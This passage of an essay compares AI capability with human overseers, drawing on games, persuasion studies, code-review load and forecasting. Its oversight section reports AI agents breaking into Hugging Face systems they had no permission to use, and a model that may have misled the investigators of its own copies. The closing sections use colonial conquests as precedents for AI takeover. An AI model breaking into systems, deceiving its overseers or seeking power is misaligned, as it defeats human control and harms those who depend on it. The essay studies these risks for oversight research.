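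Progress can also be uneven within a single game. Go programs improved gradually for decades, but by September 2015 none had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It took only months to pass through the top of the human range, which includes the experts an overseer would ask for a second opinion.

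### How far ahead chess engines are

Chess ratings let us directly compare the width of the human range with how far machines have passed it. AI Impacts gives ratings of about 800 for an adult beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014. The best engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 3558 in July 2020. The Elo formula converts the difference between two players' ratings into the share of points each can expect to score.

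| Weaker player | Stronger player | Difference in points | Weaker player's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his peak | Best engine of 2020 | 676 | 2.0 per cent |
| Beginner | Average player | 700 | 1.7 per cent |
| Beginner | Carlsen at his peak | 2,082 | About 1 in 160,000 |

Engines have improved since 2020, and against one rated 3600 Carlsen would expect about 1.6 per cent.

The best chess engine of 2020 was about as far ahead of the human champion as an average player is ahead of a beginner. The distance from beginner to champion is three times as large, so in chess, at least, the human range is wide compared with the machines' lead. That lead may still grow, since AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance.

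The rate of progress barely changed as machines passed the human champion. The best program gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. If we count a contest as close when the two sides are within 200 Elo points, so that the weaker side can expect at least 24 per cent of the score, the best players had about nine years of close competition at these rates, whereas Alexander's imaginary AI went from average intelligence to Einstein's in a day.

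These figures mix two pools of players, and a rating measures how a player does against others in the same pool. Carlsen earned his against people, while engines play mostly against other engines, so the two scales are only roughly comparable. The figure of 1 in 160,000 is also an extrapolation, because beginners hardly ever play world champions. The 2,082 points come from adding up many smaller gaps between players who do meet.

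A rating gap of the same size may also be harder to close at the top. A beginner who wants to become an average player can take lessons from many thousands of people who have already done it, while Carlsen has no human teacher 700 points above him. And chess ratings measure only who wins at chess, so these figures cannot settle the general dispute between Yudkowsky and AI Impacts.

### Crowds against champions

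Groups have tried to close a gap in skill by pooling their efforts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played a single game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the result as evidence that human brains combine poorly, since thousands of them could not beat one, though it also says the team played far better than its best members could have alone. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online forum, which he thinks substantially weakens the evidence.

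The team was strong largely because of how it organised itself. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was one of four official advisers. She recorded every line of play that members had suggested or refuted, so that they didn't repeat one another's work. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Members also used chess programs, but these gave worthless advice once each side had a queen and only a few pawns left.

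Later computer analysis showed that the team could still have drawn at move 54. One adviser recommended a move that would have held the draw, but Krush recommended one that lost. The voters couldn't tell which move was right, and they chose hers.

A crowd did better in 2025, when over 143,000 people playing together on Chess.com held Magnus Carlsen to a draw after 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Each side had 24 hours per move, and Chess.com had predicted a clear win for Carlsen (LatestLY, *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw*, 2025). They played a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on memorised openings.

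The crowd nearly lost the game at move five, when 35 per cent voted for a move that would have given away a piece. The move failed by only 700 votes. Five coaches, at least one of them a grandmaster, then helped the players look for blunders in advance. One coach said the team began asking how Carlsen could win "if we don't collapse". Carlsen felt he had a slightly better position early on, but said that afterwards "they didn't give me a single chance".

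A draw in one game is weak evidence that numbers make up for ability. The crowd had strong advisers, and a player rated 300 points below an opponent can expect to score about 15 per cent without any help. Some of the 143,000 may also have secretly consulted a chess program. Other crowds have lost. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 29 days in 2024. Carlsen won a similar game against Norway in 2014. These results suggest that a large group with good advisers and plenty of time can play somewhat above the level of its best members. The gap between those members and a modern engine is probably larger than that improvement, and none of these crowds played against an engine.

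### Head starts in chess and Go

A stronger player can also give up a piece before the game begins. Volunteers who develop the chess engine Leela Chess Zero have trained versions of it to start without a knight, a rook or the queen. A missing knight would normally decide a serious game between two grandmasters, but Leela has beaten many grandmasters in fast games without one. Grandmasters do better with more time to think, because an engine that starts a piece down depends on its opponent's mistakes, and people make more mistakes in a hurry.

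Go players have long evened out games between unequal players by letting the weaker one put extra stones on the board before the stronger one moves. In 1997 the leading Go program, Handtalk, won a prize of NT$250,000 for beating an 11-year-old child who had given it an 11-stone start. By 2019 it was people who needed the handicap. Lee Sedol played three games that year against the South Korean program HanDol. He lost the even game but won one of the two in which he had a two-stone start. Three games are far too few to measure the gap, and later programs may be stronger. Still, the games are consistent with the results from chess, because a professional can give a beginner many more than two stones.

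Players can set a fair handicap because they know what a knight or a stone is worth. Outside games, an overseer who wanted to handicap an AI system would have to guess which of its resources mattered most, and might take away the wrong one.

### What people have learned from superhuman programs

Weaker players can also study the stronger one. AI Impacts suspects the human chess record is higher than it would be without engines. Carlsen has called AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, his "hero", and commentators saw its influence on his play in 2019.

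In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero that human chess had missed. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns corresponding to chess concepts, then discarded concepts that human games already contained and those that a second program could not learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried to solve new ones. All four did better the second time.

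The grandmasters received only examples, with no verbal explanation, so people could grasp some of what AlphaZero had worked out once somebody had picked out the right positions, and for those concepts the gap was one of degree. But the researchers had deliberately filtered out concepts that were hard to teach, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's play people would be unable to learn. Four people are also too few to rule out that part of the improvement came from practice.

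People have also found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its best-known tactic was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones.

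People could understand and use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo's large rating lead had therefore not made it reliable in positions that were rare in its training games. The result is encouraging for overseers who can test a system at length before they depend on it, since the researchers needed a great many practice games to find the weakness. It also makes such a system harder to trust as a checker. KataGo's developers trained it against the trick, but the researchers found variations that still worked.

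## Advantages of speed, copying and breadth that no person has

Several of a machine's advantages don't show in board games. Players take turns, so a program that decides in a second still has to wait for its opponent, and the opponent isn't affected by how many other games the program is playing. Most overseers don't have these protections. A system might write in an hour what takes its reviewer a week to read, and a thousand copies could do the same at once. The system could do this without being better than a good human expert at any single task.

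### Speed

Some recent experiments on persuasion separate speed from skill. They matter for oversight because a system that argues for its own plan might persuade the overseer who reads the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for the position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about something non-political.

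| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

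Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead of 4.6 points comes from an analysis that pools its results across experiments. Using only the AI conversations from the same experiment, the lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

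The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as little, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from the AI being 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead.

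Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by packing in more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the paper's percentages imply that the coached debaters made only about five per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made more than twice as many. The slowed AI also took more turns, so it wrote about a quarter more words in total. At a human pace, it showed no sign of being better than the debaters at choosing what to say. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

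If speed and length explain the AI's lead, the gap was one of degree, since the debaters would have needed no new insight to keep up and anyone who controlled the chat window could have removed the AI's advantage. But people normally use AI systems at full speed. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds, and the software ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes, so participants could hardly have checked much. They were also bad at sensing errors. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. An overseer with a day to decide would be much better placed because they could look the claims up.

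In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with the AI or a canvasser. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so nobody knows whether throughput explains the difference.

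All of this happened in text, which suits a fast writer. A canvasser can use their voice and face in person, and an adviser the listener has known for years may be even more persuasive. The software also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them. The effects mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. This fading is less reassuring for oversight than for politics, because an overseer has to be persuaded only until they approve a plan. But none of the participants was an expert reviewing work in their own field, and such a person might be much harder to persuade.

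### What happened to review when output doubled

The effect of faster production on reviewers is easiest to see in software, because software companies record who read what. A programmer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

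The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer more than doubled.

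| Share of changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

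The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, all of which can take years to show. The study therefore can't show whether the missing reviews had been catching few problems or the harm from skipping them has yet to appear.

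It is also uncertain how much of the extra output came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about half. The rest of the doubling reflects changes across the whole company. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so other firms will probably see smaller gains.

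*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar decline in human attention in a wider survey of public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the others. People still looked at about 80 per cent of the changes without traces of AI, but wrote much less about each line. They reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of the changes from accounts that submit in bulk with automated tools. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because AI-written code may be wordier and AI reviewers may deal with small points before a person looks at the code.

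Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written changes take longer to review. He and colleagues found that they took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to acceptance than changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes written by AI agents are accepted faster, on average, than human ones, and suggests that the agents may be getting narrower tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes people make with AI in open-source projects are closed without explicit review, which would also shorten the process.

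According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint on software development inside Anthropic, which itself builds AI systems. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If writing took four-fifths of the time and review one-fifth, even instant writing would make the whole process only five times faster. A company that wants more than that has to shorten review, so competition puts pressure on the people who do it.

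Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems write anything that experts can't understand. The study of the 802 developers supports this argument. Its reviewers were professional programmers reading code for their own company, and they fell behind without any sign that the code was too hard for them to understand.

### Copying

A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find another person with many years of training, but a company that has trained one AI system can run a second copy as soon as it has the hardware. The copies start with the same skills and the same flaws, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

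In the persuasion experiments, participants assigned to a human persuader found a partner less often than those assigned to the AI, because they had to wait for a persuader to be free, while the AI could talk to everyone at once.

Copying makes rare faults happen more often. A surgeon who made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 operations and operated 200 times a year would make it about once in 50 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI system with the same failure rate, each doing ten tasks a day, would make it ten times a day. This is bad for patients, but an overseer who keeps records would see the fault within hours, and one repair could fix every copy. Developers can also run a copy through the same situation thousands of times before release, which nobody can do with a surgeon. The researchers who beat KataGo found its weakness by playing against a fixed copy in this way, and anyone who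 wants to exploit a system can do the same.

An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how much reading many copies of an AI system can create for the people overseeing them. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days.

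At one minute a message, reading them all would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. The messages arrived at an average of nearly ten a minute, so keeping up would have required about ten people reading at all times, or roughly 40 staff working ordinary hours. A large company could afford that, but one minute is optimistic because the investigators found that messages were hard to interpret without context.

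Much of that context was in about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned. Three investigators spent six days on them at OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If the average were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

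The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The web version of the report, published by Redwood Research, describes these agents as often unreliable and lacking in judgment, and the investigators expect some errors remain. It also says they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose own behavior was under investigation, since copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the others were copies of a single internal model. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

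Reading a random sample takes less time than reading everything, and it works well when a fault is common. A reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen messages out of 70,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that appears in 1 per cent of them. If only seven messages matter, the chance is about 3 per cent. Copying helps the overseer find the model's habits, since these will turn up in many places, but it does not help with finding a plan that a few copies discuss once.

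### Memory

An AI agent's transcript can be an exact record of its work, while a surgeon has to reconstruct an operation from memory and a few notes. The investigators could read each agent's written reasoning, which is rarely possible when investigating people. That reasoning may not fully explain why an agent acted, and most of the transcripts were missing small parts. Still, an overseer who knows where to look in the transcript has better evidence about an AI agent than about most employees.

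One copy of an AI system can also pass a file or a long list of results to the next without forgetting any of it, and the next can read it all much faster than a new employee could. When an employee leaves, some of what they knew usually goes with them.

Human overseers may meanwhile remember less about the work they oversee. A programmer who writes something remembers roughly how it works, but one who approved it quickly may not. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, with no significant gain in speed on average. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One employee's account is weak evidence,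 but the experiments suggest that the gap could widen because people who use AI help understand less. Overseers who delegate the work also lose much of the practice that made them competent to judge it.

### Breadth

A human expert's skill usually covers one field and perhaps a neighbouring one, while a single AI model can write code, discuss contracts and argue about immigration policy. In the persuasion experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, took part in both the political conversations and the fundraising, against different specialists in each, although both tasks were persuasion by text.

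When an AI system's work spans many fields, an overseer can assemble a panel of specialists, each of whom checks the part they understand. The panel can still miss faults that take knowledge of two fields to see. In a plan for a chemical plant, for example, the chemist might approve a solvent and the mechanical engineer a rubber seal, with neither knowing that the solvent dissolves the rubber. A plan that draws on ten fields has ten parts to check, plus 45 pairs of fields whose parts might conflict.

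Engineers from different fields already review plans that none of them fully understands alone by meeting and asking one another questions, so an AI system's advantage in breadth is usually one of degree. Such panels are slow and expensive, however, and the specialists have to meet again whenever the system revises the plan, which it can do in seconds. They could ask the system to explain the links between fields, but they would then depend on the system they were checking for the part of the plan that none of them understood. Code review is weak evidence of how well these panels work, because its authors and reviewers share a field.

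The breadth of present systems also has limits. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic weighted the tasks in each occupation by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them, and found that Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design. But a system that can do most of a job's tasks may still be unable to do the job, because those tasks may depend on the ones it can't do.

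### Uneven strengths and weaknesses

The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation could get through material that would have taken people decades, but they often missed which findings mattered. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of their errors. This uneven ability is an example of the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict. The investigators couldn't take the AI analysts' thoroughness as a sign of sound judgment, so they had to check the judgment separately.

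In the persuasion study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an employer who chose the most convincing model would have learned little about whether its claims were true.

An overseer can respond by testing each ability separately and keeping people on the tasks they still do better. This works only while the results are current. A surgeon who passed an examination last year probably has much the same strengths this year, but AI systems change faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had effectively reached the top of the scale.

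Long tasks have been the most consistent weakness. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which gave overseers a simple rule for deciding which tasks to check most closely. But METR estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Overseers would need to build longer tests to find out where that model starts to fail.

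## How far greater capability turns into power over events

A capability gap matters to an overseer only if the stronger side can use it to cause outcomes the overseer would want to prevent. People disagree about how often being better at a task would let an AI system do this.

### The case that power matters, not intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that greater capability would rarely turn into power over events. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and think people should worry about power rather than intelligence. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

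Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute the next step, in which a very capable system gains enough power to cause a catastrophe. Many writers on superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they concentrate on giving the system good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the system from gaining that power, for instance by limiting what it can access.

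They also think AI systems should be compared with people who are using AI. On that comparison, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most other areas. Running a nuclear reactor does need superhuman speed, but engineers use narrow automation for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole plant.

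In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. The slides don't elaborate, but presumably a chess player can't calculate enough moves, readers stop noticing improvements to a letter once it is good enough, and nobody can tell whether a drug is safe just by thinking about it. Much faster thinking would help a great deal with the first problem and less with the other two. Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

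*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that the comparison with AI-assisted people is true by definition. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it, no AI system can ever surpass them. The reply also uses chess as its example. After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and until at least 2017 he argued that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

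For an overseer, the comparison is fair only if the assisting AI is trustworthy. A player who copies an engine's moves becomes as strong as the engine, because the engine picks moves that win for whoever is using it. An overseer who asks a system to assess its own plan benefits from its ability only if the assessment is honest. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of its own copies. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about people who have a reliable assistant, but their opponents worry about cases where nobody knows whether the assistant is reliable.

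The reply also denies that intelligence and power are so loosely connected. It grants that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but points out that they hire the cleverest. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and an AI system could hire people too.

### Two forecasts and their small print

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are more confident of this when the humans work in teams, and especially when they have simple automated tools.

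Both rest on the idea of *irreducible error*, the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the event is partly random. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit in both areas. They admit that the predictions need some care to make precise, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

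Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna never rewarded accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that they never meant a biological limit. Better polling reduces the irreducible error, and training and tools, including AI, bring people closer to it. They claim that forecasting doesn't need vast amounts of calculation, so a good team with fairly simple software can get nearly all the accuracy available.

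This forecast is worded loosely enough to cover both an AI system that ties with the best people and one that beats an individual working alone.

### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run five comparisons between a team of its best AI forecasting programs, or bots, and a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the people were more accurate. The first four scores come from *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's studies, and the last comes from a later Metaculus analysis.

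| Period | Bot team's score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In 2026 the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins, and the difference between the teams was no longer statistically significant. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

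The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems against superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, although the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

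Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better. Some questions were about things like whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The AI systems also saw prediction-market prices for some questions and may have copied them, as GPT-4.5 nearly did in an earlier round. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench beat the prices they were shown, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat them either, so the finding is not evidence that people are ahead.

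On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The cup covers only four months, its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a great deal with about fifty questions a season.

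None of these results shows AI clearly beating a trained team with tools at geopolitical questions, so the forecast still holds as stated. But a gap of 20 points shrank to about one in less than a year, probably because the systems' speed let them read more, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, concedes that AI judgment is generally still worse than ours. The systems make up for it by doing in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board.

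In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander calls forecasting a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, that may well be the limit of the skill, and perhaps other skills have a similar limit. He expects it to be clear within two years whether AI levels off there.

Accuracy doesn't automatically bring power. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another seven months with the same gain, about 55,000-fold, would have made him over $100 billion, but he told Alexander he couldn't do it again. There was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar systems had begun to compete with him. He may also have been the luckiest of many who tried.

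Steering events requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if somebody took a particular action. An agent choosing between plans needs one for each plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. They are now studying the skill with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

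### Persuasion against self-interest

The second forecast is harder to test. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't settle it, because participants only rated their opinions or gave away part of a small bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out, about an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus, that people often give to charity voluntarily. In a direct test, researchers would try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics committee would allow. Neither forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, had been falsified by early October 2026, although *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the two as already falsified or soon to be.

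This forecast also covers less than an overseer needs. An official who approves a dangerous plan after reading a persuasive case for it hasn't knowingly acted against their own interests, because they thought the plan was good. People could be easy to mislead about the dangers of a chemical plant even if they are very hard to talk into obvious self-harm.

### The limit set by chaos

Some things are hard to predict for physical reasons. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so two nearly identical situations soon become very different.

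Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that a second forecaster measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely than the first. The second forecaster's error begins a thousand times smaller. But ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after about 20 days it has grown to the size that the first forecaster's error was on day one. From then on the second forecaster does no better than the first did, only 20 days later. In general,

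extra forecast time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Measuring a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 40 days. More intelligence might help the forecaster build better instruments or use the measurements well, but it would not change how quickly errors double. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no intelligence could remove the error altogether. That would take perfect measurement, which quantum physics rules out.

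According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as a bumper. Knowing the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

People still become very good at pinball by trapping the ball on a flipper, where it is predictable, and aiming from there. A thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without a weather forecast because it keeps correcting the temperature. In the example with the two forecasters, anyone who can act every two days needs a forecast for only the next two. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a capable system would likewise come up with plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.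 *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but argues that this would not stop it from outsmarting people and taking over.

Chaos therefore narrows the gap between AI systems and people in particular predictions, but it doesn't put a general limit on power. AI Impacts notes in its wiki that a superintelligence would have little advantage if people are already close to the best possible performance on most important skills, but that people would be at a serious disadvantage if they are far below it.

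### Conquests by small forces

Small forces have sometimes gained enormous power. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. The conquerors were human, like the people they defeated. Kokotajlo argues that fairly modest leads in technology and experience were enough, and that an AI system might likewise take power without being far ahead of us.

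Historians attribute much of the Spanish success to other causes. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises epidemic disease and indigenous allies, who often greatly outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler during the war. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others helped Cortés besiege the capital. Pizarro arrived just as an Inca civil war was ending, and the last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

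Disease explains much less of Afonso's success, since people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he had local allies, notably at Goa, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. The three examples also leave out expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

The objection about disease weakens the precedent because it means the conquerors' own abilities achieved less than they seem to have. I find the objection about allies less comforting.

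The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and Cortés only had to learn those reasons and use them. An AI system that can write to thousands of people at once might also find some who would help it, for money or out of conviction.

Unlike the Spaniards, who arrived with their own ships and weapons, an AI system starts out on computers that other people own and can switch off. This favours overseers for as long as the system stays on those computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already reached computers they had no permission to use.

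### Where capability pays

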